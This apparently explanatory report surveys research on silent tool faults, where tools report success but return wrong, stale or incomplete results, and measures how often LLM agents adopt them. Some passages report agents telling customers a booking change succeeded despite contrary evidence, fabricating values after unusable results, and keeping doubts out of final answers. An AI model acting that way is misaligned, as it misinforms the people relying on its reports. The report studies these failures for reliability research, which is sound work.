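# Silent Tool Faults and AI Agents That Act on Wrong Tool Outputs

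## What a silent tool fault is and where it arises

A silent tool fault occurs when a software tool reports success and returns a response that looks normal but is wrong, out of date, incomplete or unusable. The problem matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as search engines and databases, and reading what they return. An agent usually has no other way to observe the world. If a flight database returns last week's price in the usual format, the agent has little reason to doubt it, and the person who reads the agent's answer has even less. Researchers use several names for the problem, including silent error, silent failure and quiet failure, and their definitions differ in what they cover.

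### The agent's loop

Suppose a scientist asks an agent how many tumour samples in a catalogue passed quality control. The model cannot answer this on its own, so it writes a request to count the records with type "tumour" and quality status "pass". A tool is any function, service or program an agent can call, such as this catalogue. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside software, gives database queries, web service calls and computations as examples.

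The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, finds the request in that text, runs it and determines which text from the result the model receives. The catalogue returns a status, which records whether the call succeeded, and a payload, which holds the content, such as `{"total_count": 41}`. The harness adds the request and the payload to the conversation and passes the full conversation back to the model, which can then make another call or write its answer, "41 samples".

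InfoQ (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model produces a final message for the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* adds that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one such turn. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a test of agents on e-commerce tasks, write one step of the loop as three equations:

a(t) = A(q, h(t), T)
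o(t) = E(a(t))
h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here q is the user's question, T is the set of tools and h(t) is the history so far. The agent A chooses an action a(t), the environment E returns an observation o(t), and the harness appends both to the history. The third equation doesn't depend on whether o(t) is true, so a wrong result is added just as a correct one would be, and the agent chooses every later action from a history that includes it.

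### The definition

An agent sends a request x to a tool, which would return the result o = f(x) if it worked correctly. A silent fault occurs when the agent receives a different result, o′, in a response that has the expected form and reports success. In the catalogue example, o is 41. If the catalogue ignores the quality filter and counts every tumour sample, o′ might be 212, returned with HTTP status 200, the standard success code. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi built a benchmark of 400 synthetic records around such faults.

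Not every "different" output is a fault. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial web services, reports a query that returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 when repeated moments later, which nobody would call a fault. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the subject, sets a threshold. The distance d(o, o*) between the actual output o and the ideal output o* needs attention only when it exceeds some ε beyond which the task result gets worse. Zhang and colleagues instead require a difference in "task-relevant meaning". This wording has the advantage of covering a number that is correct digit for digit but that the agent has no way to interpret.

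A faulty result has the "expected form" when it keeps the type and shape of the real result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, produces such faults artificially by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or removing one element from a list. A program that checks only the format would accept either result.

In a signalled fault, by contrast, the tool reports its own failure, for instance with an error message or a timeout. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool does this by setting the flag `isError: true` in the result the model reads, according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lists failed service calls and dates in the wrong format among the problems to report this way. But some code has to notice a problem before it can set the flag, and a service that discards a filter it does not recognise treats the request as normal.

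Wrong answers can also start with the agent. It may mistakenly ask for samples that failed quality control and receive an accurate count of them, so that f(x) is right for the wrong x. Or it may receive 41 and report 47, fabricating an answer despite a good result. Repairing the tool would not help in either case. Tool faults and agent errors can also occur together. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive an unusable payload and then invent the missing value.

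It is not always clear whether a wrong result comes from a bad call or a silent fault. Li and colleagues sent four requests to one commercial people-search service, looking for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the service's own spelling, `vp` and `51,200`, they got 28,417 results. With `vice_president` they got zero. With `51-200` they got 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, so the service had evidently ignored the limit. All four responses reported success. Li and colleagues reject the view that the caller should have spelled the values correctly, because the service's published schema (its machine-readable description of valid requests) declared the seniority field as free text, which made `vice_president` a reasonable guess.

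Dip and colleagues agree about discarded filters but disagree about zeros. If a service applies a mistyped value literally and finds no match, they consider its behaviour correct. The two positions differ less than they seem to if f(x) can include a refusal. When a service accepts only a fixed list of terms, it should return an error for any other term, and a zero marked as a success is a silent fault. If the service accepts any text as a value, zero is the correct result for the query as written, even if the query contains a mistake. The agent often cannot tell which kind of service it has called.

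### Five kinds of silent fault

The simplest kind of silent fault is a wrong value. Sun and colleagues gave models a broken calculator that returned `21` for (2 + 3) × 5. The figure of 160,884 people above is also a wrong value, but a more realistic one, because it is an accurate count of something other than what the caller asked for.

A stale value is one that used to be correct. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one. A payload such as `"Chancellor of Germany: Olaf Scholz"` passes any plausibility check because it was true for years, and it may not contain a date that would show it is outdated.

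A tool result can be incomplete even when every item in it is accurate. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a service that holds 10,000 matching records and returns the first 1,000 as `{"records": [...]}`, with no total. The agent then reports on "the records".

Other payloads contain nothing usable. Sethi and colleagues use `{"status":"ok","data":null,"message":"Query executed, no rows returned"}` and an account balance that reads `#Zx!!` or `[REDACTED]`. An unreadable balance only loosely fits the phrase "expected form", since a careful reader would see at once that something had gone wrong, but it belongs here because the tool reported success. An empty result is a fault only if there was something to find, and most empty results are correct.

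In the last kind, the value is correct but the agent misreads it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, uses scores equal to −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q measures statistical significance and a smaller Q means a stronger result. A payload of `{"score": 50}` therefore means Q = 0.00001. An agent in the audit by Singh and colleagues took the score for a general confidence rating. They attribute the mistake to the agent because the database's documentation gives the formula. That seems fair if the agent could see the documentation. If it received only the number, without its unit, scale or numbering system, the payload lacked information the agent needed, and it makes more sense to count the case as a silent fault.

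These kinds overlap. A list that lacks this month's records is both stale and incomplete.

### From the source to the model

A number may pass through half a dozen programs, often maintained by different people, before a model reads it. An error can enter at any point, and the later programs will usually work correctly and pass it on.

A silent tool fault can start in the source data, and care at later steps won't correct it. Singh and colleagues found that AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists "Progenome" as a habitat, though it is actually a reference database of genomes.

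A service often reads from its source through a cache, which stores copies of earlier results for speed, or an index, which makes records searchable. Either may lag behind the source. An index may also fail to distinguish between similar records. Singh and colleagues found that the search in ChIP-Atlas returns similar matches instead of exact ones, and in one test it failed to separate a molecule from a chemically modified version of it. A cache can also turn a signalled fault into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system. In one of them, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page into a cache, where it was stored like any other data. A language model later read the page and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to its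 user as a routine digest.

The service stage is the best measured. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one with a success status and the wrong content. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Such faults depend partly on design, since some services reject parameters they do not recognise and others let them pass. Li and colleagues found that malformed requests drew an error in 111 of 111 cases when the service's schema stated the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values. When only a sentence in the documentation stated the rule, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently. All the requests went through a common gateway that checked them against the schemas, so the 111 errors reflect what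 a validator can enforce as well as how the services themselves behave.

Services also change after developers have built agents around them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that labels a viewer's interests. The viewer mostly watches local football, and one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the label changes from "local sports" to "blockchain". Both are valid labels, so no format check would catch the change.

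The next component is the wrapper, a small program that translates the agent's call into the service's format and translates the response back. Wrappers can lose information in the process. ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their effects on health, has a field showing which laboratory submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The wrapper that Singh and colleagues examined omits this field, so an agent sees all the submissions but cannot tell which ones count.

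An output formatter may then rearrange the result, for example by sorting lines of text into named fields. Wu describes a parser that assigned lines to fields by position, three lines to a record. The text came from a language model that sometimes omitted a line, and one missing line would put the lines after it in the wrong fields.

The harness is the last stage before the model. It may cut a long payload short or misrepresent what happened. While using ToolMaze, a benchmark for agents with failing tools, Dip and colleagues noticed that its harness ran only the first of several calls in a reply but kept the whole reply in the history. The model then saw calls that had never run and treated them as done. If the model misreads a payload that arrived complete and clear, that is the agent's own error.

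Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures by hand in 15 scientific tools, of which 52 arose in the service's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper. These figures are not rates, because the team looked where documentation and bug reports already suggested problems. The count also includes features that an interface lacks altogether, which return no response and so are not silent faults in the sense above. Still, few of the failures they found began with the model. Wu's incidents fit this pattern, since the ones that stayed hidden longest, up to 60 days, arose where components connect. However, those incidents come from one system, and its own operators classified them.

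### Older terms from dependable computing

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. By these definitions, a catalogue that returns 212 when it should return 41 has failed. One component's failure is an external fault for a component that relies on it, so "silent tool fault" describes the tool's failure from the agent's side.

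The same taxonomy sorts failures by what goes wrong. In a content failure, the information is incorrect. In a timing failure, it comes too early or too late, and in a halt failure, the service stops. The taxonomy also classes failures as signalled or unsignalled, depending on whether the system warns its user. A silent tool fault is an unsignalled content failure. This includes stale values, because they arrive promptly but their content is old.

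The term "silent" has two conflicting meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a failure in which the system delivers nothing at all. Designers sometimes want this, because a fail-silent system stops instead of sending out erratic values, and missing output is easier to notice than a wrong number. In the literature on agents, "silent" means that output continues without a warning. Wu compares this to gray failure, a closer concept from cloud engineering, in which a component degrades while its monitors report that it is healthy.

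They also define trust as "accepted dependence". One measure of it is how far a system lacks the means to tolerate failures in what it depends on. By this measure, an agent that cannot check the content its tools return trusts them completely, even if its language is cautious. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to copy a faulty tool's output instead of giving their own answer.

Finally, the taxonomy separates malicious faults from accidental ones. Someone causes a malicious fault by planting false text on a web page for agents to find, or by running a service that deliberately returns false answers. Defending against such faults is a problem for computer security, and this report covers only accidental faults. These include unintended results of deliberate design choices. For example, a developer may make a service ignore unknown parameters so that it is easier to use, and a wrong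 count that results is still accidental. A check that catches accidental faults may fail against an attacker who knows about it and prepares answers that satisfy it. Dip and colleagues included one adversarial fault in their benchmark, a service that gives false counts consistent with one another. Their main check cannot detect it because it works by comparing counts from related queries.

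## How often agents accept wrong tool outputs

Agents often accept wrong tool outputs, even on questions they can answer correctly without a tool. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers alter a tool's response and record what the agent does. Measured acceptance rates range from under 2 percent to 100 percent, depending on the model, the tool and the kind of error.

### The broken calculator and the household robot

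In 2024, Sun and colleagues generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed five language models the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the output might be 21 (one digit replaced), 205 (a digit inserted) or −25 (the sign flipped). The team pasted this output into the prompt and asked for an answer, so the models did not call the calculator themselves.

GPT-3.5 solved 85.3 percent of the problems without a calculator, using the best of three prompting methods. It solved 98.7 percent with a correct calculator and 22.7 percent with the broken one. GPT-4 fell from 89.7 percent without a tool to 76.0 percent with the broken one, and Gemini-1.5 fell from 90.3 to 83.7 percent, so even the strongest models did better with no tool. Sun and colleagues write that the largest drop was 47 percent, but in their results GPT-3.5 fell 62.6 points from its score without a calculator.

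Sun and colleagues then tried three kinds of warning. The first was a plain disclaimer that the tool can make mistakes, the second added a confidence score for each output, and the third was a checklist that told the model to check the sign, magnitude and digits. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 percent, and the other two warnings did about as well. With the disclaimer, Command-R+ went from 60 to 84 percent, and GPT-4, which had less room to improve, went from 86 to 89 percent. The disclaimer is the most realistic of the three, because the researchers computed the confidence score by comparing the wrong answer with the right one, which no real calculator could do, and wrote the checklist around the errors they had inserted.

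The models did better when they only had to accept or reject an output. On an even mix of correct and wrong outputs, GPT-3.5 judged 79 percent correctly without a warning. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs too. Rejections depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the numerical size of the error. The models rejected outputs much less often when the right answer was above a million.

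The calculator's errors were artificial, so Sun and colleagues also tested two tools that make errors naturally. Both belonged to a simulated household robot. Its object detector might label a tomato as an apple, and its action planner might output an instruction to pick up a pillow that was out of reach. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro used the robot's camera image to decide whether to accept each output. These decisions were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed errors against false alarms. On the planner, the two models scored 43 and 49 with no help, and 60 and 65 with step-by-step reasoning and a checklist. On the detector, neither scored above 69. The models often identified the detector's mistakes but could not judge whether they mattered for the robot's task, so they rejected many outputs that were good enough.

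These experiments showed that models can rely too much on a tool, but they left out most of what an agent does. Later researchers let agents call the tools themselves, choose their own queries and call again if a result seemed wrong. The researchers also began to separate questions the model could answer without a tool from questions it could not.

### Three tools and 14 models

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, testing 14 models, most of them small or inexpensive members of the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. Each model used three tools, one at a time.

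For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Before they saw the results, another language model removed the right answer and rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. In the plausible version, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. Yang and colleagues also tried wrong answers that were correct for an unrelated question, and ones that were invented names or impossible numbers, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971. The wrong answer to a question stayed the same in every search, so the agents could not detect the error by searching again.

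The next tool was a sub-agent, a second language model that does part of the agent's work. The agent had to summarise three named documents, and for each one the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. Yang and colleagues either replaced one main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

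The code runner executed programs that the agent wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues changed every number o that the program printed to

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o ÷ r,  where r = 1 + p/100

p sets the size of the error, and s is +1 or −1, which reversed the sign in half the problems. If the right answer is 250 and p is 20, the agent sees 300, 208.3, or the negative of either. For small errors, p was between 1 and 100, so r was at most 2. For large errors, p was between 101 and 10,000, so r was as high as 101. Running the code again gave the same wrong number, but an agent could still have found the fault by printing the number 1, which would have shown the multiplier itself.

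### Adoption and override

Yang and colleagues report two rates:

adoption rate = (runs whose final answer uses the wrong value) ÷ (runs in which a tool returned the wrong value)

override rate = the same fraction, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the tool

A question counts as one the model can answer if at least two of three attempts without the tool are correct.

For example, the chancellor of Germany on 21 April 2026, the date fixed for the experiment, was Friedrich Merz. Suppose a model names Merz in two of three attempts without a tool, then gets a search tool whose altered results name Olaf Scholz. Answering "Scholz" raises both rates, and answering "Merz" lowers them. An answer that gives both names without choosing does not count as adoption. If the model had failed to name Merz on its own, the run would count only toward the adoption rate.

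Because of this last case, adoption alone does not show overreliance. A model that does not know the chancellor has no better source than the search results, and search tools are meant to supply such facts. A high adoption rate might mean only that the questions were hard. The override rate rules out this explanation because it counts cases where the model could have given the right answer but gave the tool's answer instead.

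The averages over all 14 models were as follows.

| Tool and alteration | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or impossible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code runner: small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
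| Code runner: large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

In search, the models answered 54.7 percent of the questions correctly on their own. If that is roughly the share of questions they knew, the figures for plausible wrong answers imply that they adopted the wrong value on a little over 80 percent of the questions they did not know. They adopted it less often on questions they knew, but still more than half the time. In arithmetic, the two rates are close because the models could solve 85.3 percent of the problems unaided.

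No model consistently rejected wrong outputs from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B accepted only 4.9 percent of the small errors from the code runner but 67.7 percent of the plausible wrong answers from search. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85 to 94 percent of the arithmetic problems on their own, but on the problems they could solve, they gave the code runner's wrong number as their answer 49 to 60 percent of the time.

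A high override rate does not prove that trusting the tool was a bad policy, because a model cannot identify which of its own answers are right. Suppose a code runner is correct 99 percent of the time and a model's own arithmetic 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the code runner about 95 percent of the time. An agent that always believed the code runner would be right 99 percent of the time in ordinary use, but would have an override rate of 100 percent in an experiment where every output is wrong. This does not justify accepting every output in the table, because some were implausible no matter how reliable the tool had been. Examples are a negative product of two positive numbers from the code runner and search results that named "11" as the German chancellor.

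### Stronger models and harder tasks

Because most of the 14 models were small, Yang and colleagues repeated the plausible search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9 to 59.3 percent and override rates from 33.3 to 40.0 percent. These rates are lower than the averages for the smaller models but still substantial. They are imprecise because each model answered each question only once without the tool. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent.

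Rates were higher on some harder tasks and lower on others. On 60 questions that required two to four linked facts, three models with a search tool had an average adoption rate of 58.9 percent and an override rate of 47.3 percent. On 871 arithmetic word problems with a code runner, the rates were 21.5 and 21.4 percent. The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long documents, where the agent could ask a sub-agent for a reading report. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, agents chose the matching wrong option 94.7 percent of the time, and 91.9 percent on questions they had answered correctly without the report. Those correct answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than usual, because the models averaged only 40.3 percent with four options and must have guessed some of them.

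In other tasks, the agent used one tool to look up a literary fact, found the matching number in a table, and used the code runner to calculate with it. With correct outputs, six models got over 98 percent of these tasks right. When both tools returned wrong values, accuracy fell to 26.2 percent if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8 percent if it came from web search. Override rates were between 48 and 66 percent for each tool in each pairing, so combining tools did not make the agents noticeably more careful with either one.

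### What made acceptance more likely

Plausibility had the largest effect in search, where agents adopted a believable wrong answer more than five times as often as the answer to an unrelated question. They also adopted invented names and impossible numbers almost three times as often as unrelated answers, probably because "Teslan Fengrave", the invented chancellor, at least has the form of a person's name, while an unrelated answer such as "11" does not.

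In arithmetic, whether an error reversed the sign affected adoption more than the error's size did. Agents adopted 56.3 percent of small errors that kept the sign and 14.7 percent of those that reversed it. This agrees with the broken calculator results, where GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 spotted flipped signs most easily. Adoption also varied by operation, from 13.0 percent for addition to 42.7 percent for multiplication and 57.1 percent for logarithms, which suggests that agents best resist errors where they can easily estimate the result.

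Agents also adopted wrong values more often when facts change quickly. The adoption rate was 59.7 percent for facts that never change, 66.1 percent for slow-changing ones and 76.6 percent for fast-changing ones. The rise seems to come mainly from models knowing fewer of the fast-changing answers, rather than from agents deferring more to search on current affairs. The override rates barely differ, at 53.9, 53.6 and 56.1 percent. All 14 models knew the unchanging fact that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several still answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results. Familiarity had a similar effect with the sub-agent, where adoption was 24.0 percent for papers published before the models' training ended and 55.4 percent for later ones.

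Whether a wrong value came from the tool or the user made a large difference only for the code runner. Across six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of the wrong numbers the code runner returned, but only 1.8 percent when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. For search, the rates were 75.4 percent through the tool and 77.4 percent from the user, and for the sub-agent they were 39.0 and 36.7 percent. The gap for code is hard to interpret because agents with the code runner also had instructions to use it, so they may have reported its output partly because they thought that was the task. Still, the gap suggests that an experiment that pastes tool results into the prompt, like the 2024 broken calculator experiment, could now miss most of the problem. It also shows that the models could often do the arithmetic well enough to reject a wrong number, and some agents express doubts in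 their reasoning that they leave out of the final answer.

### Noisy tools and misleading tools

A wrong output can also damage a task without appearing in the answer. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this wider effect by adding noise to existing tests of 24 models. Some noise came from users, such as contradictory instructions. The rest came from tools, which failed outright or returned incomplete, incorrect, misleading or redundant content. Average accuracy fell by 20.8 percent. That figure combines user noise with tool noise and signalled faults with silent ones, so it doesn't measure the harm from silent faults alone. Tool noise did more damage than user noise. On τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81 to 61 percent with tool noise and to 72 percent with user noise. Of the tool faults, outright failures did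 the most damage, and incomplete or redundant responses did less.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are not generally more robust to noise. But Yang and colleagues found that both sizes of Qwen3 they tested adopted fewer plausible wrong values when they reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues' results for tool noise partly agree with this finding, since six of the eight models they tested on τ²-bench with and without extended reasoning lost a smaller share of their score when they reasoned.

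Most of these comparisons set a faulty tool against a working one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RITE*, tests whether an agent with a misleading tool would do better if the tool returned nothing. The researchers kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps fixed, and changed only what each call returned. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate pages, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with irrelevant passages instead of the ones it requested. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8, respectively.

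GPT-4o could evidently answer many of the questions without any evidence, since it scored 52.7 that way, but irrelevant passages removed almost all of that advantage. With those passages it used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps, and its low score does not mean that it accepted a wrong value nearly every time. In a small trial closer to the usual kind of silent fault, Zhang and colleagues shifted a calculator's whole-number results by about 10 percent. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 14 percent of the word problems, compared with 52 percent in the fallback condition and 83 percent with a correct calculator.

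The damage depended heavily on whether the fault persisted. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, well above its score with no evidence. All the models in this study are old now, so these scores may not hold for newer ones. The comparison with an empty tool is still useful, because without it a drop from 44.8 to 4.7 could be attributed entirely to losing the tool's help.

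### What fault-injection tests can establish

An adoption rate shows how often a wrong value reached the agent's answer, but not whether the agent ignored evidence against that value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference in 1,191 runs with injected faults, using five agents on simulated airline and retail tasks.

In one test, a customer asks the agent to change a flight, and the booking tool reports success but leaves the reservation as it was. An agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. One agent might check before telling the customer that the change has gone through, another might check afterwards, and a third might never check. If the first agent sees the unchanged booking and still announces the change, it has ignored evidence, whereas the third never gathered any. A plain adoption rate counts both the same way.

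In the main analysis of 141 such runs, the agents accepted the false success as real in 101. In 57 of these, the contradicting evidence never appeared, and in 27 it appeared only after the agent had relied on the false report. Only the remaining 17 support the claim that an agent relied on a wrong output after evidence against it had arrived. The agents also differed greatly in whether they checked for such evidence. GPT-5.6-luna reread the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false success in one. DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the contradicting record in its 30 runs and accepted the false success every time its behaviour could be classified. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, the number of matched runs in which agents accepted the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

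Agents sometimes accepted a wrong output even when they had the evidence to detect it. In another test, the tool returned a round-trip booking with the return date moved to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same response, so the agents could have noticed the contradiction from the start, but they adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs. He and colleagues warn that their rates describe these particular tasks and are not estimates for agents in general.

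The same distinction limits what Yang and colleagues' findings on search can show. Because the rewriting removed the right answer from every result, an agent could not have found contrary evidence by searching again. It could only use what it already knew to reject the wrong answer, and the override rate measures how often it failed to do so. The rate can't show what the same agent would do if one result named Scholz and another named Merz. Conflicting results like these are common on the real web.

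Grading is another source of error. Yang and colleagues used a language model to decide whether search answers had adopted the wrong value, and it agreed with human judges in 98.5 percent of 200 cases. Judging longer runs is harder. In a test by He and colleagues, a language model read each whole run along with a description of the fault, and it reported adoption in 16 of 20 runs in which human reviewers had found none. An automated judge can apparently detect a fault and wrongly report that the agent relied on it.

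Adoption rates also do not measure how often tools go wrong. If one search in 200 returned a plausible wrong answer and agents adopted 68 percent of those answers, about one search in 300 would lead to a wrong final answer. None of the experiments described here measures how often tools return plausible wrong answers in ordinary use, so they cannot be used to estimate how many wrong answers users receive.

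They also do not compare injected faults with natural ones on the same task, and there are reasons to expect the two to differ. Wang and colleagues took their categories of noise from logs of real use, but tuned the noise to harm a reference model as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. Working code runners do not normally multiply every number they print by a hidden factor. Natural faults can also produce much larger errors than injected ones. When the drug database ChEMBL ignored a misnamed filter, its count was almost 700 times too large, well beyond the largest multiplier that Yang and colleagues used. Such an error might be easier for an agent to catch because of its size, or harder because the number is a correct count of something else.

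## Why noticing a wrong output is different from acting on it

An agent can suspect that a value is wrong and still pass it on. Suppose an agent controls a car with a 50-litre tank, and the fuel gauge returns 70 litres. To handle this well, the agent has to notice that the number is impossible, change what it does next (perhaps by reading the gauge again), finish the task correctly, and tell the user about anything it could not resolve. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, points out that a wrong final answer does not by itself show which step failed.

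### Noticing and recovery in 1,920 trials

Kraishan separately measured whether models noticed a wrong output, changed course and recovered. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles. The simulations run as real programs, so a researcher can inspect the state an agent leaves behind. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it responds, and an "instruct" model from the same family, which skips this phase.

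Each faulty trial contained one fault, which occurred once, and later calls worked normally. Three types of fault produced an error message. These were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter that the tool rejected. The fourth type was silent and returned a plausible wrong value. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, including fault-free ones, and analysed 1,694 after dropping those in which the planned fault never occurred.

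| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3 percent of signalled faults overall. Timeouts and wrong values both occurred at a median of step two, so timing doesn't explain the 33-point gap between them.

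To measure noticing, Kraishan asked a language model to judge whether an agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. The judge saw one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, but was not told whether a fault had occurred. Kraishan also coded 100 trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that both had coded. An earlier scheme distinguished agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that explained it away, but human and judge disagreed too often for it to be useful. Because the measure depends entirely on what agents write, an agent that spots a wrong number and calls the tool again without comment counts as not having noticed.

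The 58.8 percent figure needs some correction in both directions. Agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of fault-free trials, so some apparent detections of wrong values must be remarks they would have made anyway. If they made such remarks at the same rate in both conditions, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in about 44 percent of the trials where they would otherwise have made none, since (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44. The same calculation gives 88 percent for signalled faults. But the 58.8 percent figure also counts as misses some wrong values that nobody could have noticed. A share price that is 20 percent too high, or a list with one item missing, may look ordinary unless something earlier in the conversation contradicts it.

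### Why the end states looked normal

The right-hand column of the table seems to show that silent faults did little harm. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if every public field in the environment ended with the same value as in a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Because agents vary from run to run, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. The 60.4 percent recovery rate after a wrong value is within that variation.

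But a wrong value that an agent only reads can change its report without changing the environment. If the user asks how much fuel is left and the gauge returns a wrong number, the agent gives a wrong answer but the car is unchanged. The end state would differ only if the agent acted on the number, for example by buying fuel. Kraishan's tool faults altered the returned text but left the underlying data intact, which made a normal end state even more likely. The measure therefore detects damage to the environment but misses cases where the agent misinforms the user.

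*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with ToolMaze, which tests whether agents can find another way to complete a task when a tool goes wrong. Recovery fell by around 37 percent when the wrong outputs came without an error message. Some of ToolMaze's faults are permanent, whereas Kraishan's never lasted beyond one call, so an agent that accepts a wrong output is probably more likely to fail the task in ToolMaze than in Kraishan's test.

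The missing tool shows the opposite mismatch. Agents noticed it as often as they noticed a timeout, but recovery fell to 39.9 percent because noticing that a tool is missing does not provide a replacement. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials when they noticed the problem and 55.7 percent when they did not. This comparison is misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed. After also adjusting for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance. Part of the apparent benefit of noticing arises because models that notice more also recover more.

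### Whether reasoning models do better

In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups did not differ reliably in recovery. Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation may help a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a returned value.

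The evidence for this is thin. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen result was clear. The comparison also pooled all four faults, most of them signalled, so it is weak evidence about silent faults. An agent counted as "changing course" if its next action used a different tool or different arguments from the call that went wrong, so an agent that missed a silent fault and moved on to its next planned step would also count.

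Yang and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models usually adopted fewer wrong tool outputs when they reasoned. With plausible wrong search results, the larger model adopted the wrong answer 75.7 percent of the time without reasoning and 57.7 percent with it, while the smaller model's rate fell from 81.9 to 63.1 percent. With small errors from the code runner, the larger model's rate fell from 37.9 to 19.2 percent and the smaller model's from 52.2 to 39.4 percent. Better arithmetic does not fully explain this, because the rates also fell on problems that the models could solve without the tool. However, the smaller model adopted slightly more of the code runner's large errors when it reasoned, a difference that could be due to chance.

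These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Kraishan recorded what an agent said straight after one result, while Yang and colleagues recorded its final answer. A reasoning model that quietly discards a wrong number and answers from its own calculation has failed to notice the error by Kraishan's measure but has resisted the tool by Yang and colleagues' measure. The adoption rate matters more to someone who only needs the right answer, but an agent that silently corrects the error is not much help to someone who needs to know that a database is broken.

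### Doubts that never reach the user

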